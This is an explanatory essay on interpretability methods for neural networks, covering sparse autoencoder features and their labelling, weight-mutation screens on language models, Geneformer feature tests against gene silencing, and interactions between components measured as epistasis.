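The team then tested the feature's causal effects. They ran the model on Arabic text, subtracted the feature's contribution and let the model finish its calculation. Tokens in Arabic script became less likely, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. The team then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value. Instead of just continuing the list, the model produced text that matched the feature's label.

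A researcher who studied only neurons would probably never have noticed the Arabic script feature. When the team collected the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, Arabic script appeared only once across all the neurons. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The team also looked for the feature in a second model, trained on the same data from different random initial weights. The second model's dictionary contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original feature. This suggests that researchers can sometimes match features between networks by what activates them.

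This is about as complete as the evidence for a single feature gets, but the example was an easy one. Bricken and colleagues chose features that a simple formula could check, and no such formula exists for text about fantasy games, for example. Their model also had only one layer, so the features acted almost directly on the logits and their effects were easier to read than those of features in the middle of a deep network.

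To get a fairer picture of the typical feature, one member of the team scored a random sample of features and neurons by hand. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant that the rater couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The median for features was 12, which meant that the rater had a confident, specific guess that also fitted the feature's effect on the output. But the features didn't capture everything the layer does, since the model lost 21% of the benefit it normally gets from the layer when the team replaced the layer's activity with a reconstruction from the dictionary features.

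### Unexpected features, splitting and absorption

Researchers using the reverse approach can find things that nobody would have thought to search for. Bricken and colleagues found that one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly respond to the word "the", each in a different context. One is active on "the" in mathematical writing and raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Bricken and colleagues had expected the model to represent "the" and "mathematics" separately and combine them.

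They suggest two explanations. The penalty in the loss may have pushed the autoencoder towards overly specific features, in which case the hundred versions of "the" reflect the autoencoder more than the model. Or the model itself may use features this specific, because a dedicated feature can make sharper predictions than the sum of "words that follow *the*" and "words found in mathematics". They think the second explanation is at least partly right.

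Another surprise came from base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three. Two of these seemed to respond most to different characters, roughly letters for one and digits for the other. The third puzzled the team until they found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. A forward study of this is hard to imagine, because someone would first have had to suspect that a tiny language model treats encoded text differently from other encoded data.

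The growth from one base64 feature to three is an example of feature splitting. A dictionary of 16,384 features contained many more base64 features. The splits don't form a neat tree, because two features in a small dictionary can partly merge as well as divide in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, and that small dictionaries give a coarse summary of it. If so, the choice of dictionary size matters less. They also acknowledge that there may be no correct number of features.

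Feature splitting complicates the analogy between features and genes, because two laboratories that ablate "the base64 feature" may remove quite different things if their dictionaries differ in size.

Absorption, which is harder to notice, happens when a general feature stops responding in some cases because a more specific feature covers them instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) lists it among the known faults of these tools. It can arise because the loss function penalizes total feature activation. Suppose a model represents "capital city" and "Paris" as two directions at right angles, and that on the word "Paris" its activity is 3 along the first and 4 along the second. With one feature for each direction, the penalty is 7λ. If the Paris feature instead points along the combination of the two, it can reconstruct the same activity alone at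 strength 5, and the penalty is only 5λ.

The capital-city feature is then active for Rome and Madrid but inactive for Paris. A researcher who ablated it and tested the model on Paris would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Paris as a capital. The fact that the Arabic feature does not activate on "al-" may be a mild case of the same thing.

### Automated labels

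Writing labels by hand is slow. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 first received passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a label. Then, given only the label, it predicted the neuron's activations on other text. Each label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

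If a neuron has one main meaning and several weaker ones, a label that covers only the main one can still correlate highly with the neuron's activations. Suppose the activations on four words are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the label predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0. The label misses the fourth word, but the correlation is still 0.97 because the strong activation on the second word dominates.

Even by this generous measure, the vast majority of labels scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a label scoring at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many that were. The method also worked worse on larger models. Some labels probably failed because the neuron had many unrelated meanings, which no short label can capture well. But GPT-4's labels were also worse than those written by people,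 and they improved when the team prompted it to come up with counterexamples and revise.

A label of this kind describes only what activates the neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label would be "full stops" in both cases. Bricken and colleagues therefore added a second test when they applied the method to dictionary features. They asked a language model to use each label to pick out the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The language model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Later researchers linked features in attribution graphs, which trace how the features affect one another on a given prompt.

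Labelling has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with a stronger commercial one, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Lower costs matter because dictionaries for the larger Llama 3.1 models could contain hundreds of millions or even billions of features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

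Scoring has also changed. Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, so most recent studies use easier tasks. In "detection", a language model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it uses the label to predict whether the tokens highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure for labeling features and testing the labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy then used the label to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Half of them did, at various strengths. For a random sample of 200 features from one autoencoder with 73,728, the average share of correct predictions was 0.90.

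A score of 0.90 sounds better than it is, because the test contains equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In ordinary text, most features are nearly always inactive. Suppose a feature is active in 10 out of 10,000 passages, and its label is right 90% of the time for both active and inactive passages. Someone using the label would correctly pick out 9 of the 10 active passages, but would also pick out 999 of the 9,990 inactive ones. Fewer than 1% of the passages they picked out would actually activate the feature. The balanced test is fine for comparing autoencoders, but it is much less useful for judging whether a researcher could use the label to predict when a feature will be active in practice.

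### Labels that fail outside the top examples

A label based on a unit's strongest examples may be wrong about everything else. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checks for this on a small language model. It first scores labels on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages, as Bills and colleagues had done, and then on random passages only, where the scores are significantly lower.

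Despite the drop, features still scored higher than the alternatives the team compared them with, especially in the early layers. Random passages are also a weak test of features that are rarely active, so the researchers think this check probably understates how good the features are relative to the alternatives.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons more strictly. It treats each label as two claims. The first is that the neuron is active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. The second is that the model uses the neuron to process the concept, so changing the neuron should change what the model does with the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident labels made many errors about when the neurons were active, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts.

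Those results are for neurons, and dictionary features do better on most measures. But researchers label features in much the same way, from the passages that activate them most strongly. Checking a feature at every level of activity guards against the problem. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic feature and reported that only a quarter of its weakest activations were on Arabic script.

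### Random networks and random directions

A label could also score well because of the text or the labelling method, even if the network had learned nothing interesting. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running the whole procedure on untrained networks as a control.

They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another they used the models as they were before training. They trained a TopK autoencoder on several layers of each model, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a Llama model write and test labels for them.

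In the largest model, the scores for random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. In the smaller models, the trained networks outscored the random ones more clearly. The team also ran the trained models with each token's vector replaced by fresh random numbers at every occurrence. Those scores were close to chance, so the test can detect a complete absence of structure.

Features in a random, untrained network can have good labels, probably because the network still carries information about which word it has just read. A feature that is active only on the word "nature", for example, is very easy to label correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a handful, even in later layers, whereas in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

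Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. The resulting features were either tied to a single token or impossible to interpret. They concluded that the trained model's features were clearly richer, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. Heap and colleagues object to average label scores because a feature that detects a word can score as high as one that detects an idea. They do not claim that features from trained networks are meaningless.

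Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse. They kept the trained network, a version of Google's Gemma 2, and made the autoencoder partly random. In the version that did best, each feature's direction started at random and could only turn a limited amount during training. These are their headline scores:

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activity rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
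| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying because it is a causal test. The researchers copy feature activity from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. A small program learns which features to copy. With tens of thousands of features available, the program can apparently find a combination that works even when the directions are close to random.

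However, directions kept "close to random" could still change considerably. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which let it turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Freezing the directions completely lowered the share of variation rebuilt to 0.58 and the fact-changing score to around 0.6. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the features had labels scoring above 0.7. Training therefore does help, but the usual scores barely distinguish an autoencoder that has learned freely from one whose learning was constrained.

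In the same paper, the team trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity whose true features were known. They made the activity by combining 3,200 invented features, some much more common than others, in a space of 100 dimensions. All four autoencoders rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the TopK design recovered 43%. If real dictionaries are like this, a researcher who works through one feature at a time will find mostly common features, and some entries may not correspond to anything the model uses.

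### Features compared with simpler methods

In 2025 Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark for detecting a concept in a model's activity and for steering the model towards it. Simple methods beat dictionary features at both tasks. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better. For detection, one of the better methods used a difference of average activities, which is also how many steering vectors are computed.

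Anyone who already knows which concept they want should therefore probably start with one of these methods. But both need the concept in advance, which makes them forward methods. Nobody could have used them to discover that a model has a separate feature for base64 that encodes text, because nobody would have written prompts to test for it. A benchmark that begins with a list of concepts cannot measure how useful features are for finding concepts that aren't on the list.

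Some of the poor steering may also come from picking the wrong feature. A researcher who wants the model to write about law might pick a feature labelled "legal text", but the label describes what activates the feature, and a different feature may be better at making the model produce legal text. Choosing features by their measured effect on the output would be fairer, but it would take more work than choosing them by label.

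Korznikov and colleagues cite poor results in applications as one reason for their checks, but describe their findings as criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, but the results leave the burden of proof with anyone who claims that a particular feature matters.

### Checking labels against gene silencing

Features found in a network trained on biological data can be compared with decades of laboratory results, whereas it is hard to say what the correct features of English text would be. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used this advantage to study Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers each trained on RNA measurements from at least 30 million human cells. Both models treat a cell as a list of genes, much as a language model treats a sentence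 as a list of words.

Kendiukhov trained a TopK autoencoder on every layer of both models and found 82,525 active features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. To label each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped with known gene groups in five databases, such as genes in the same pathway. He used the same statistical test for every feature and no language model. About 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features matched at least one known group. Some matches were very clear, such as a feature whose top genes all take part in cell division.

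Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-labelled features in one of Geneformer's later layers. For the typical feature, the model's predictions changed 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted the label as for other genes. For six of the features, the ratio was above 10. So in Geneformer, many labels passed a causal test as well as a descriptive one. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, but he had to give that model the same value for every gene instead of real measurements, which may have spoiled the result.

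The final test used data from the genome-wide experiment by Replogle and colleagues. Kendiukhov picked 100 of the genes they had turned down. Of these, 48 encode transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and a database called TRRUST lists many of their known targets. The test went as follows:

1. Take 20 cells in which the gene was turned down, and run their RNA measurements through Geneformer.
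2. Find the features whose activity differs clearly from their activity in unaltered cells.
3. For each transcription factor, check whether the top genes of those features include more of its known targets than chance would predict.

Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, so the model's features do respond to changes in the cell. But the features that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%, below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

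One possible reason is that the autoencoder had learned from a single type of cell. Kendiukhov trained new autoencoders on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells, and the number of matches rose to 5 out of 48. However, none of the original three transcription factors was among the five, so the increase looks much more like chance than improvement. He concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself, which has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which.

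This conclusion is plausible but somewhat stronger than the test supports. As Kendiukhov notes, TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true targets. Some of the targets it lists may not respond in the cell type Replogle and colleagues used. Twenty cells is a small sample for such patchy measurements, and far fewer than the original experiment typically had for each gene. It would help to know how many of the 48 transcription factors show the expected pattern in the raw RNA from the same cells. If only a handful do, even a perfect model would have scored badly. The work is a single-author preprint, and Kendiukhov ran the silencing test only on Geneformer.

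Still, the atlas shows that an accurate label can mislead. A feature labelled "cell cycle" may well respond to cell-cycle genes, and ablating it may affect the model's predictions for those genes more than for others. Geneformer could pass both tests just by learning that these genes rise and fall together. But a biologist might reasonably take the label to mean that the model has captured how the cell cycle is controlled. The silencing test is the relevant evidence for that claim, and most of the transcription factors failed it.

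## Mutation experiments on the weights of language models

Ablating dictionary features alters a network's activity, but two teams have altered the weights instead, working in opposite orders. In an experiment much like a mutagenesis screen, Hu and colleagues altered every block of weights in the layers of two language models and recorded how the text changed. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, first chose one unusually active row of weights in each of 22 models and then measured how much the model depended on it.

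### Altering every block

The first team studied Llama2-7b and Zephyr. Each model has about seven billion weights and 32 layers, and each layer contains seven matrices (tables of weights). In an attention block, the query and key matrices determine how much importance each head gives to earlier positions, the value matrix determines what information the head collects from them, and the output matrix adds the result to the running total. In a feedforward block, the gate and up matrices set the neurons' activations, and the down matrix turns these into the block's output.

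With blocks of 64 by 64 weights, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 64 × 64 = 4,096 blocks. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and its block count follows from the dimensions that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, give for that model:

| Matrices in each layer | Weights in each matrix | Blocks in each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Query, output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 |
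| Key, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Gate, up, down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 14,336 |

That makes 53,248 blocks per layer and about 1.7 million in the model. The team altered each block in three ways, setting all its weights to zero, to the highest value in the matrix or to the lowest. A complete screen of Zephyr on one prompt therefore takes about 5.1 million altered models.

The experiments used few prompts. Two were requests for a sorting program, one in Python and one in Java. Three were requests for descriptions of the life cycle of *Drosophila*, the achievements of Isaac Newton, and the role of the protein p53 in cancer. The last test was a set of 21 multiple-choice questions on international law, of which the unaltered model answered 14 correctly.

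### Zeroing a block rarely changes the text

In most cases, the highest and lowest values changed the text several orders of magnitude more often than zeros did. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the zero mutations from the rest of their analysis. This is a pity, because zeroing is the alteration most like a knockout.

The test was extremely sensitive because a single changed word counted as a phenotype. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a small model set to always output the most probable token gave identical text just 41% of the time when only the format in which the computer stored numbers was changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that switching to another type of graphics processor can also change the text, because the two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. Once one token differs,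 all the text after it may differ too.

A changed text is therefore weak evidence that a block matters. Altered versions of Zephyr produced at least 45,000 different texts from the *Drosophila* prompt alone. This minimum follows from the team's sample for a later test, which had 136,522 mutations and at most three per distinct text.

The same sensitivity makes the zeroing result more convincing. If the model usually writes exactly the same text without a block, the block probably contributes very little to that text. But each block holds less than a millionth of the model's weights, and the team altered only one at a time, so a group of blocks could still be essential.

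The highest and lowest values are harder to interpret. Setting a block to the highest value removes its normal contribution and adds a large, abnormal one. Since removing the contribution rarely matters, most of the damage must come from what the mutation adds. The change therefore resembles a gain-of-function mutation that gives a gene a new and harmful activity more than it resembles a knockout. The resulting map shows where the model is easy to disrupt, which may not be where it stores or computes anything specific.

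### Severe effects cluster in rows and columns

Most of the changes were mild, such as one different answer out of 21. The team identified the severe ones using the multiple-choice score and the similarity of word counts in the descriptions. This similarity is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. In Zephyr, 922 mutations both cut the score to 8 or less and reduced the similarity of the *Drosophila* text to below 0.5. That is about one in 3,700 of the mutations to the highest or lowest value. They fell in only 14 of the model's 224 matrices, and over 90% lay in columns of no more than four matrices. Llama2-7b had 421 such mutations, with a similar pattern.

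The most consistent cluster was in the value matrices. In Llama2-7b, columns 22 and 39 of blocks were sensitive in several layers and on many prompts, as was column 32 in Zephyr.

These positions match an earlier discovery that Hu and colleagues do not cite. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in the running total are thousands of times larger than the typical one. They occur at the first token and a few others, and always in the same places in the vector. In Llama2-7b the places are 1415 and 2533, and in Mistral 7B the place is 2070. Dividing by 64 gives the column of blocks that reads each number:

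- 1415 / 64 = 22.1, which is in column 22
- 2533 / 64 = 39.6, which is in column 39
- 2070 / 64 = 32.3, which is in column 32.

Each value matrix has 64 columns of blocks, so three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. They also have a plausible explanation. A weight's contribution is the weight multiplied by its input, so changing the weight has a larger effect when the input is large. With invented figures, raising a weight from 0.01 to 0.5 changes its contribution by about 0.5 if the input is 1, but by about 20 if the input is 40. The tokens with massive activations also receive most of the attention in later layers, so changing the values that heads take from them affects almost every other token.

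This explanation is incomplete because column 39 was also sensitive in the first layer of Llama2-7b, before the massive activations appear. Still, two quite different methods agree on the sensitive columns, which makes them the best-supported finding of the screen.

Sun and colleagues also ran a control that the screen lacks. They set the massive activations in Llama2-7b to zero in the layer where they first appear, and the model's accuracy on standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they set them to their average values instead, accuracy did not noticeably change. The model depends on these activations being large but does not use them to carry information about the particular text, a distinction that a map of sensitive weights cannot show.

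Hu and colleagues also describe a subtler pattern in many matrices, where two columns were complementary in that where one was sensitive to the highest value, the other tended to be sensitive to the lowest. This could simply result from the arithmetic. If the inputs to one column of blocks add up to 3 and the inputs to another add up to −3, setting a block's weights to 0.5 makes each of its outputs 1.5 in the first column and −1.5 in the second. Setting them to −0.5 reverses the signs, so the highest value in one column acts like the lowest value in the other. The pattern may therefore reflect the signs of the inputs more than how training organised the weights. It was also noticeably stronger with one random seed than with another.

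### Mutations that affect text but not answers

Mutations in certain columns of the down matrix in Zephyr's layer 30 severely altered all three descriptions, but no mutation in that matrix changed any of the 21 multiple-choice answers.

These weights may matter for knowledge as well as for writing, because the multiple-choice test may have been too insensitive to show an effect. A description could run to 150 tokens or more, including the prompt, and the model picked each new token partly at random, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. If the correct letter was well ahead of the others, a mutation could have cut its lead considerably without changing the answer. Recording the probabilities of the four letters would have given a fairer comparison.

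Some other mutations lowered the multiple-choice score without affecting the *Drosophila* description. Differences in sensitivity cannot easily explain these results, because the description should have been the more sensitive test. The two tasks probably depend on partly different weights. However, the multiple-choice questions also came with five worked examples, so the prompts differed in length and format as well as subject.

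Mutations in two rows of layer 28's gate matrix made Zephyr give responses other than A, B, C or D. About a third of these mutations left no usable answers. With the rest, Zephyr still answered some questions with a letter, which always matched the unaltered model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. These mutations seem to have interfered more with giving an answer in the right format than with choosing one. A researcher who looked only at the total score might have thought that the model had lost its knowledge of law.

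### The "writer" mutations

A few mutations made Zephyr respond to the *Drosophila* prompt with verse or dialogue. One altered model wrote a poem about watching embryos through a microscope, and another wrote a conversation with a character who hopes to become a fly. The team called these "writer" mutations and tested them on 151 prompts, 150 of which came from ChatGPT. With one mutation, 101 of the 151 outputs began with "staring". The unaltered model's most common first word was "The", which began 76 outputs.

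The altered models still understood most of the prompts, and the team reports that they did about as well as the original on the coding tasks. They wrote well in response to literary prompts but did noticeably worse on factual ones. Some mutations in Llama2-7b also led to unusual first words, but its style did not change.

There is fairly good evidence that these mutations change Zephyr's style, because the effect appeared on many prompts besides the one that revealed it. It is much less clear that these weights are responsible for poetry in the unaltered model. A response that begins with "staring" is unlikely to become an encyclopaedia entry, so the mutation might only make that first word more probable, and the otherwise normal model then continues in a suitable style. A simple control would be to give the unaltered Zephyr the same prompts followed by "staring" and see whether it writes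 verse.

Hu and colleagues found that mutations with the same favourite first word usually fell in one row of blocks or a few rows, even when they were in different layers, and they leave the reason open. For the down matrices, the likely explanation is that each row of blocks writes to the same 64 places in the running total, whichever layer it is in. When all the weights in a block are equal, the block adds the same amount to all 64 places. Two mutations in the same row therefore push the running total in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions, so a writer mutation may be an accidental form of steering. The strength of the push depends on the column.

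Little evidence supports the paper's broader suggestion that the two models' maps differ because of how thoroughly each model was trained. Llama2-7b and Zephyr also differ in architecture and training data, and two models are too few to separate these causes.

Later researchers have used gentler alterations and repeated them more often. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), each affected weight changes by a random proportion of its own value:

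new weight = old weight × (1 + *ε*)

Here *ε* is a random number that averages zero and whose typical size is adjustable, so the researchers can see whether more noise does more damage. They tested the altered models on 185 picture-naming items and repeated each condition with 50 random seeds, which changed both the affected units and the noise. This design is much better for estimating how reliable an effect is, but applying it to 1.7 million blocks one at a time would take a great deal of computation.

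### Starting from unusually active rows

Tzanakakis and colleagues avoided this by testing only a few rows of the down matrix in each model. Each row computes one number in the feedforward block's output, so zeroing a row stops the block from adding to that place in the running total without changing what it adds to the other places.

The team ran each model on a sample text or DNA sequence and recorded the largest absolute output of each row. They divided this by the layer's median to get an activity ratio, and accepted a row as a candidate if its ratio was at least 5. This gave 16 of the 22 candidates. The other six came from an earlier procedure or from published work on single weights whose loss ruins a model. The team chose all the candidates before measuring any damage, so the order was component-first.

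Sixteen of the models process text and six process DNA. Some predict the next token and others fill in hidden ones. The team measured each model's loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A higher loss means worse predictions.

The researchers compared each candidate with five random rows from the same layer. Zeroing the candidate did more damage than zeroing the median random row in 20 of the 22 models. When they halved the weights instead, the candidate still showed the greater damage in 18.

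Random rows are a weak control because they were only 3–8% as large as the candidates on the team's measure. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the five largest other rows in each layer. Zeroing the candidate still did more damage than the median for these rows in 19 models, and halving it did more in 20. Zeroing one of the large rows typically raised the loss by only about 0.1%. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a similar result for individual weights in five models, where altering weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. High activity is evidently a better guide to importance than large weights.

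It is still a rough guide. The reported effect of zeroing a candidate row ranges from a 0.79% fall in loss to a 698.87% rise. The upper figure would raise a loss of 2.5 to about 20, well above the 10.8 of a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens. The lower figure is doubtful because, in the paper's methods section, the fall is 13.2% for the chosen row in DNABERT-2, a DNA model. For most models the effect was small, and the median gap between candidate and random rows was only 0.88 percentage points.

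### Structure does not predict severity

The team next asked whether a row's weights show how important it is. In these models, a neuron's activation is roughly the product of two numbers, one from its gate weights and one from its up weights. The output of row *k* for an input **x** is therefore approximately

output<sub>k</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> d<sub>ki</sub> (**g**<sub>i</sub> · **x**)(**u**<sub>i</sub> · **x**)

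where **g**<sub>i</sub> and **u**<sub>i</sub> are the gate and up weights of neuron *i*, and d<sub>ki</sub> is the weight from that neuron to row *k*. All these weights combine into one matrix for the row, U<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> d<sub>ki</sub> **g**<sub>i</sub> **u**<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>. Its singular values, σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub> and so on, measure how strongly the row responds to different patterns in the input. The team calculated two things from them:

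- size = √(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² + …)
- concentration = σ<sub>1</sub>² / (σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² + …)

If the singular values are 3 and 1, the concentration is 9/10, so the row responds mainly to one pattern. Many candidates had a concentration close to 1, but so did other large rows in the same layers. In 7 of the 22 models, at least one of these rows was more concentrated than the candidate.

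Concentration had almost no relationship with damage across the 22 models, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean that the two put the models in the same order, and 0 that they are unrelated). The correlation for size was 0.44, but it disappeared among the ten models that predict the next token of text. These samples are small, and the uncertainty interval for concentration runs from −0.39 to 0.51, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Still, the results show that neither measure is good enough to replace the experiment of zeroing the row.

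Comparing one row from each model also mixes differences between rows with differences between models. The team therefore zeroed 36 rows, one at a time, in a single layer of each of two models: SmolLM2-1.7B, which writes text, and GENERator, which writes DNA sequences. They chose rows from across the range of activity. Among rows with an activity ratio below the threshold of 5, zeroing more active rows did not do more damage. Among rows above the threshold, it generally did, with rank correlations between activity and damage of 0.98 in SmolLM2 and 0.64 in GENERator. The team decided to analyse the two groups separately only after seeing the data, so this result needs confirmation.

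Even above the threshold, the ratio was a poor guide to the amount of damage. These are three of the rows in SmolLM2:

| Row | Rank by activity | Activity ratio | Rise in loss when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 1 | 3,181.7 | 698.9% |
| 749 | 2 | 358.6 | 2.2% |
| 161 | 4 | 63.5 | 287.2% |

Mutating row 161 did 130 times as much damage as mutating row 749, although row 161 was much less active. The main experiment missed row 161 because it tested only the top candidate in each model. Testing rows one at a time can also miss effects. In DNABERT-2, mutating either of two rows alone did little damage, but mutating both did a great deal.

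How the researcher prepares the input can also affect the choice of candidate. The chosen row in DNABERT-2 had an activity ratio of 153 with the model's usual special markers in the sequence and about 1 without them. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar dependence in Mistral 7B, where a marker at the start of the text triggers massive activations that otherwise appear at the first full stop. The exact content of the input seems to matter less for the chosen rows. In the 20 models where the team could check, the candidate remained the most active row in its layer on all 24 new inputs.

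### Restoring one position in GENERator

The most convincing part of the study concerns row 2371 in layer 4 of GENERator. This row was most active at the first position, which holds a marker for the beginning of the sequence. The team tested whether the row matters only there by removing or restoring its contribution at chosen positions:

| Contribution of row 2371 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact | 6.385 |
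| Removed everywhere | 8.754 |
| Removed only at the first position | 8.722 |
| Removed everywhere except the first position | 6.386 |
| Removed everywhere, then restored at the first position | 6.386 |
| Removed everywhere, then restored at a matched other position | 8.754 |

Restoring one position undid almost all the damage:

(8.754 − 6.386) / (8.754 − 6.385) = 0.9996.

This is the neural network equivalent of a genetic rescue, and it is more precise than the rescue of *O-fut1* in flies, which restored a whole gene. Restoring the row's contribution at the matched position is an important control, because it shows that the rescue depends on where the contribution is restored.

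Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the first position might be special. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so an attention block always transforms it in the same way. In the text models they studied, this pushes almost any first token towards a direction that makes an early feedforward block produce extreme values. Later layers then receive nearly the same vector whatever the token was, and many heads attend to that position by default. The first position in GENERator also received 38% of the attention, about 33 times an even share. But Tzanakakis and colleagues did not alter the attention, so they could not tell whether row 2371 causes this.

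Removing the row also changed the DNA that GENERator generated. The share of the bases G and C fell from 42% to 31%, and restoring the first position brought it back to 41%. The share fell in the same way when the team replaced the row's weights with a random direction, at a strength that raised the loss by about the same amount. This suggests that the shift is a general effect of serious damage at that point in the model rather than evidence that row 2371 controls GC content, although the team tried only one random direction.

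## Redundant and interacting components

Removing row 2371 damaged GENERator because nothing else in the model made up for the loss. Often other components can compensate, so removing one changes little or nothing. A forward researcher who ablates components one at a time will miss such a component. A reverse researcher who starts from it will measure no effect and may conclude that it has no function. Both mistakes come from assuming that a component does nothing if the model can work without it.

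In *The molecular underpinnings of fertility*, a review of genetic work on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, Mei and Singson (2020) call redundancy a blind spot of forward screens. About 30% of the worm's genes encode proteins with at least one paralog, a related protein whose gene arose by duplication. Nobody knows how many of these paralogs can stand in for each other. The genes *egg-1* and *egg-2*, which the egg needs for fertilisation, can partly replace each other. Researchers found them by reverse genetics, having chosen them because their proteins looked like receptors on the egg's surface. Reverse geneticists have an advantage here because they can see from the DNA sequences that two genes are near-copies and remove both.

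### Measuring an interaction

Epistasis means that the effect of altering two parts together differs from the sum of their separate effects. If d(A) is the damage from removing A, and d(AB) is the damage from removing A and B together, then

E(AB) = d(AB) − d(A) − d(B)

Each d is a single effect, like an entry in the earlier table of effects, while E now stands for the interaction. Two simple cases give opposite signs:

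| Arrangement | d(A) | d(B) | d(AB) | E(AB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable parts | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Parts in series | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If two parts are interchangeable, either can do the whole job, so damage appears only when both are removed. If they work in series, removing either one stops the process, and removing the other as well does no further harm. If the interaction term E is zero, the effect of removing both is the sum of their separate effects.

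The sign of the score depends on what the researcher measures. Geneticists often record fitness, such as growth speed, instead of damage, which gives interchangeable parts a negative score. Adding the separate effects is also only one way to predict the joint effect. Suppose yeast grows at half speed without gene A, at half speed without gene B and at a quarter of normal speed without both. Each loss halves growth whether or not the other gene is present, so the genes seem independent. But the damages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so the additive formula gives 0.75 − (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.25. Calzone, Barillot and Zinovyev (2015), in *Predicting genetic interactions from Boolean models of biological networks*, compared four ways of predicting the joint effect in simulations and found that the best one could change with the model, the phenotype and the starting conditions. For language models, adding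 increases in loss is the same as multiplying the factors by which probability falls, so an interaction in the loss may disappear when the researcher measures probability, or vice versa.

### Interactions between rows of weights

Tzanakakis and colleagues measured a large positive interaction between two rows in layer 9 of the DNA model DNABERT-2. Removing row 264 raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing row 294 raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, so

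E = 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = +2.0118.

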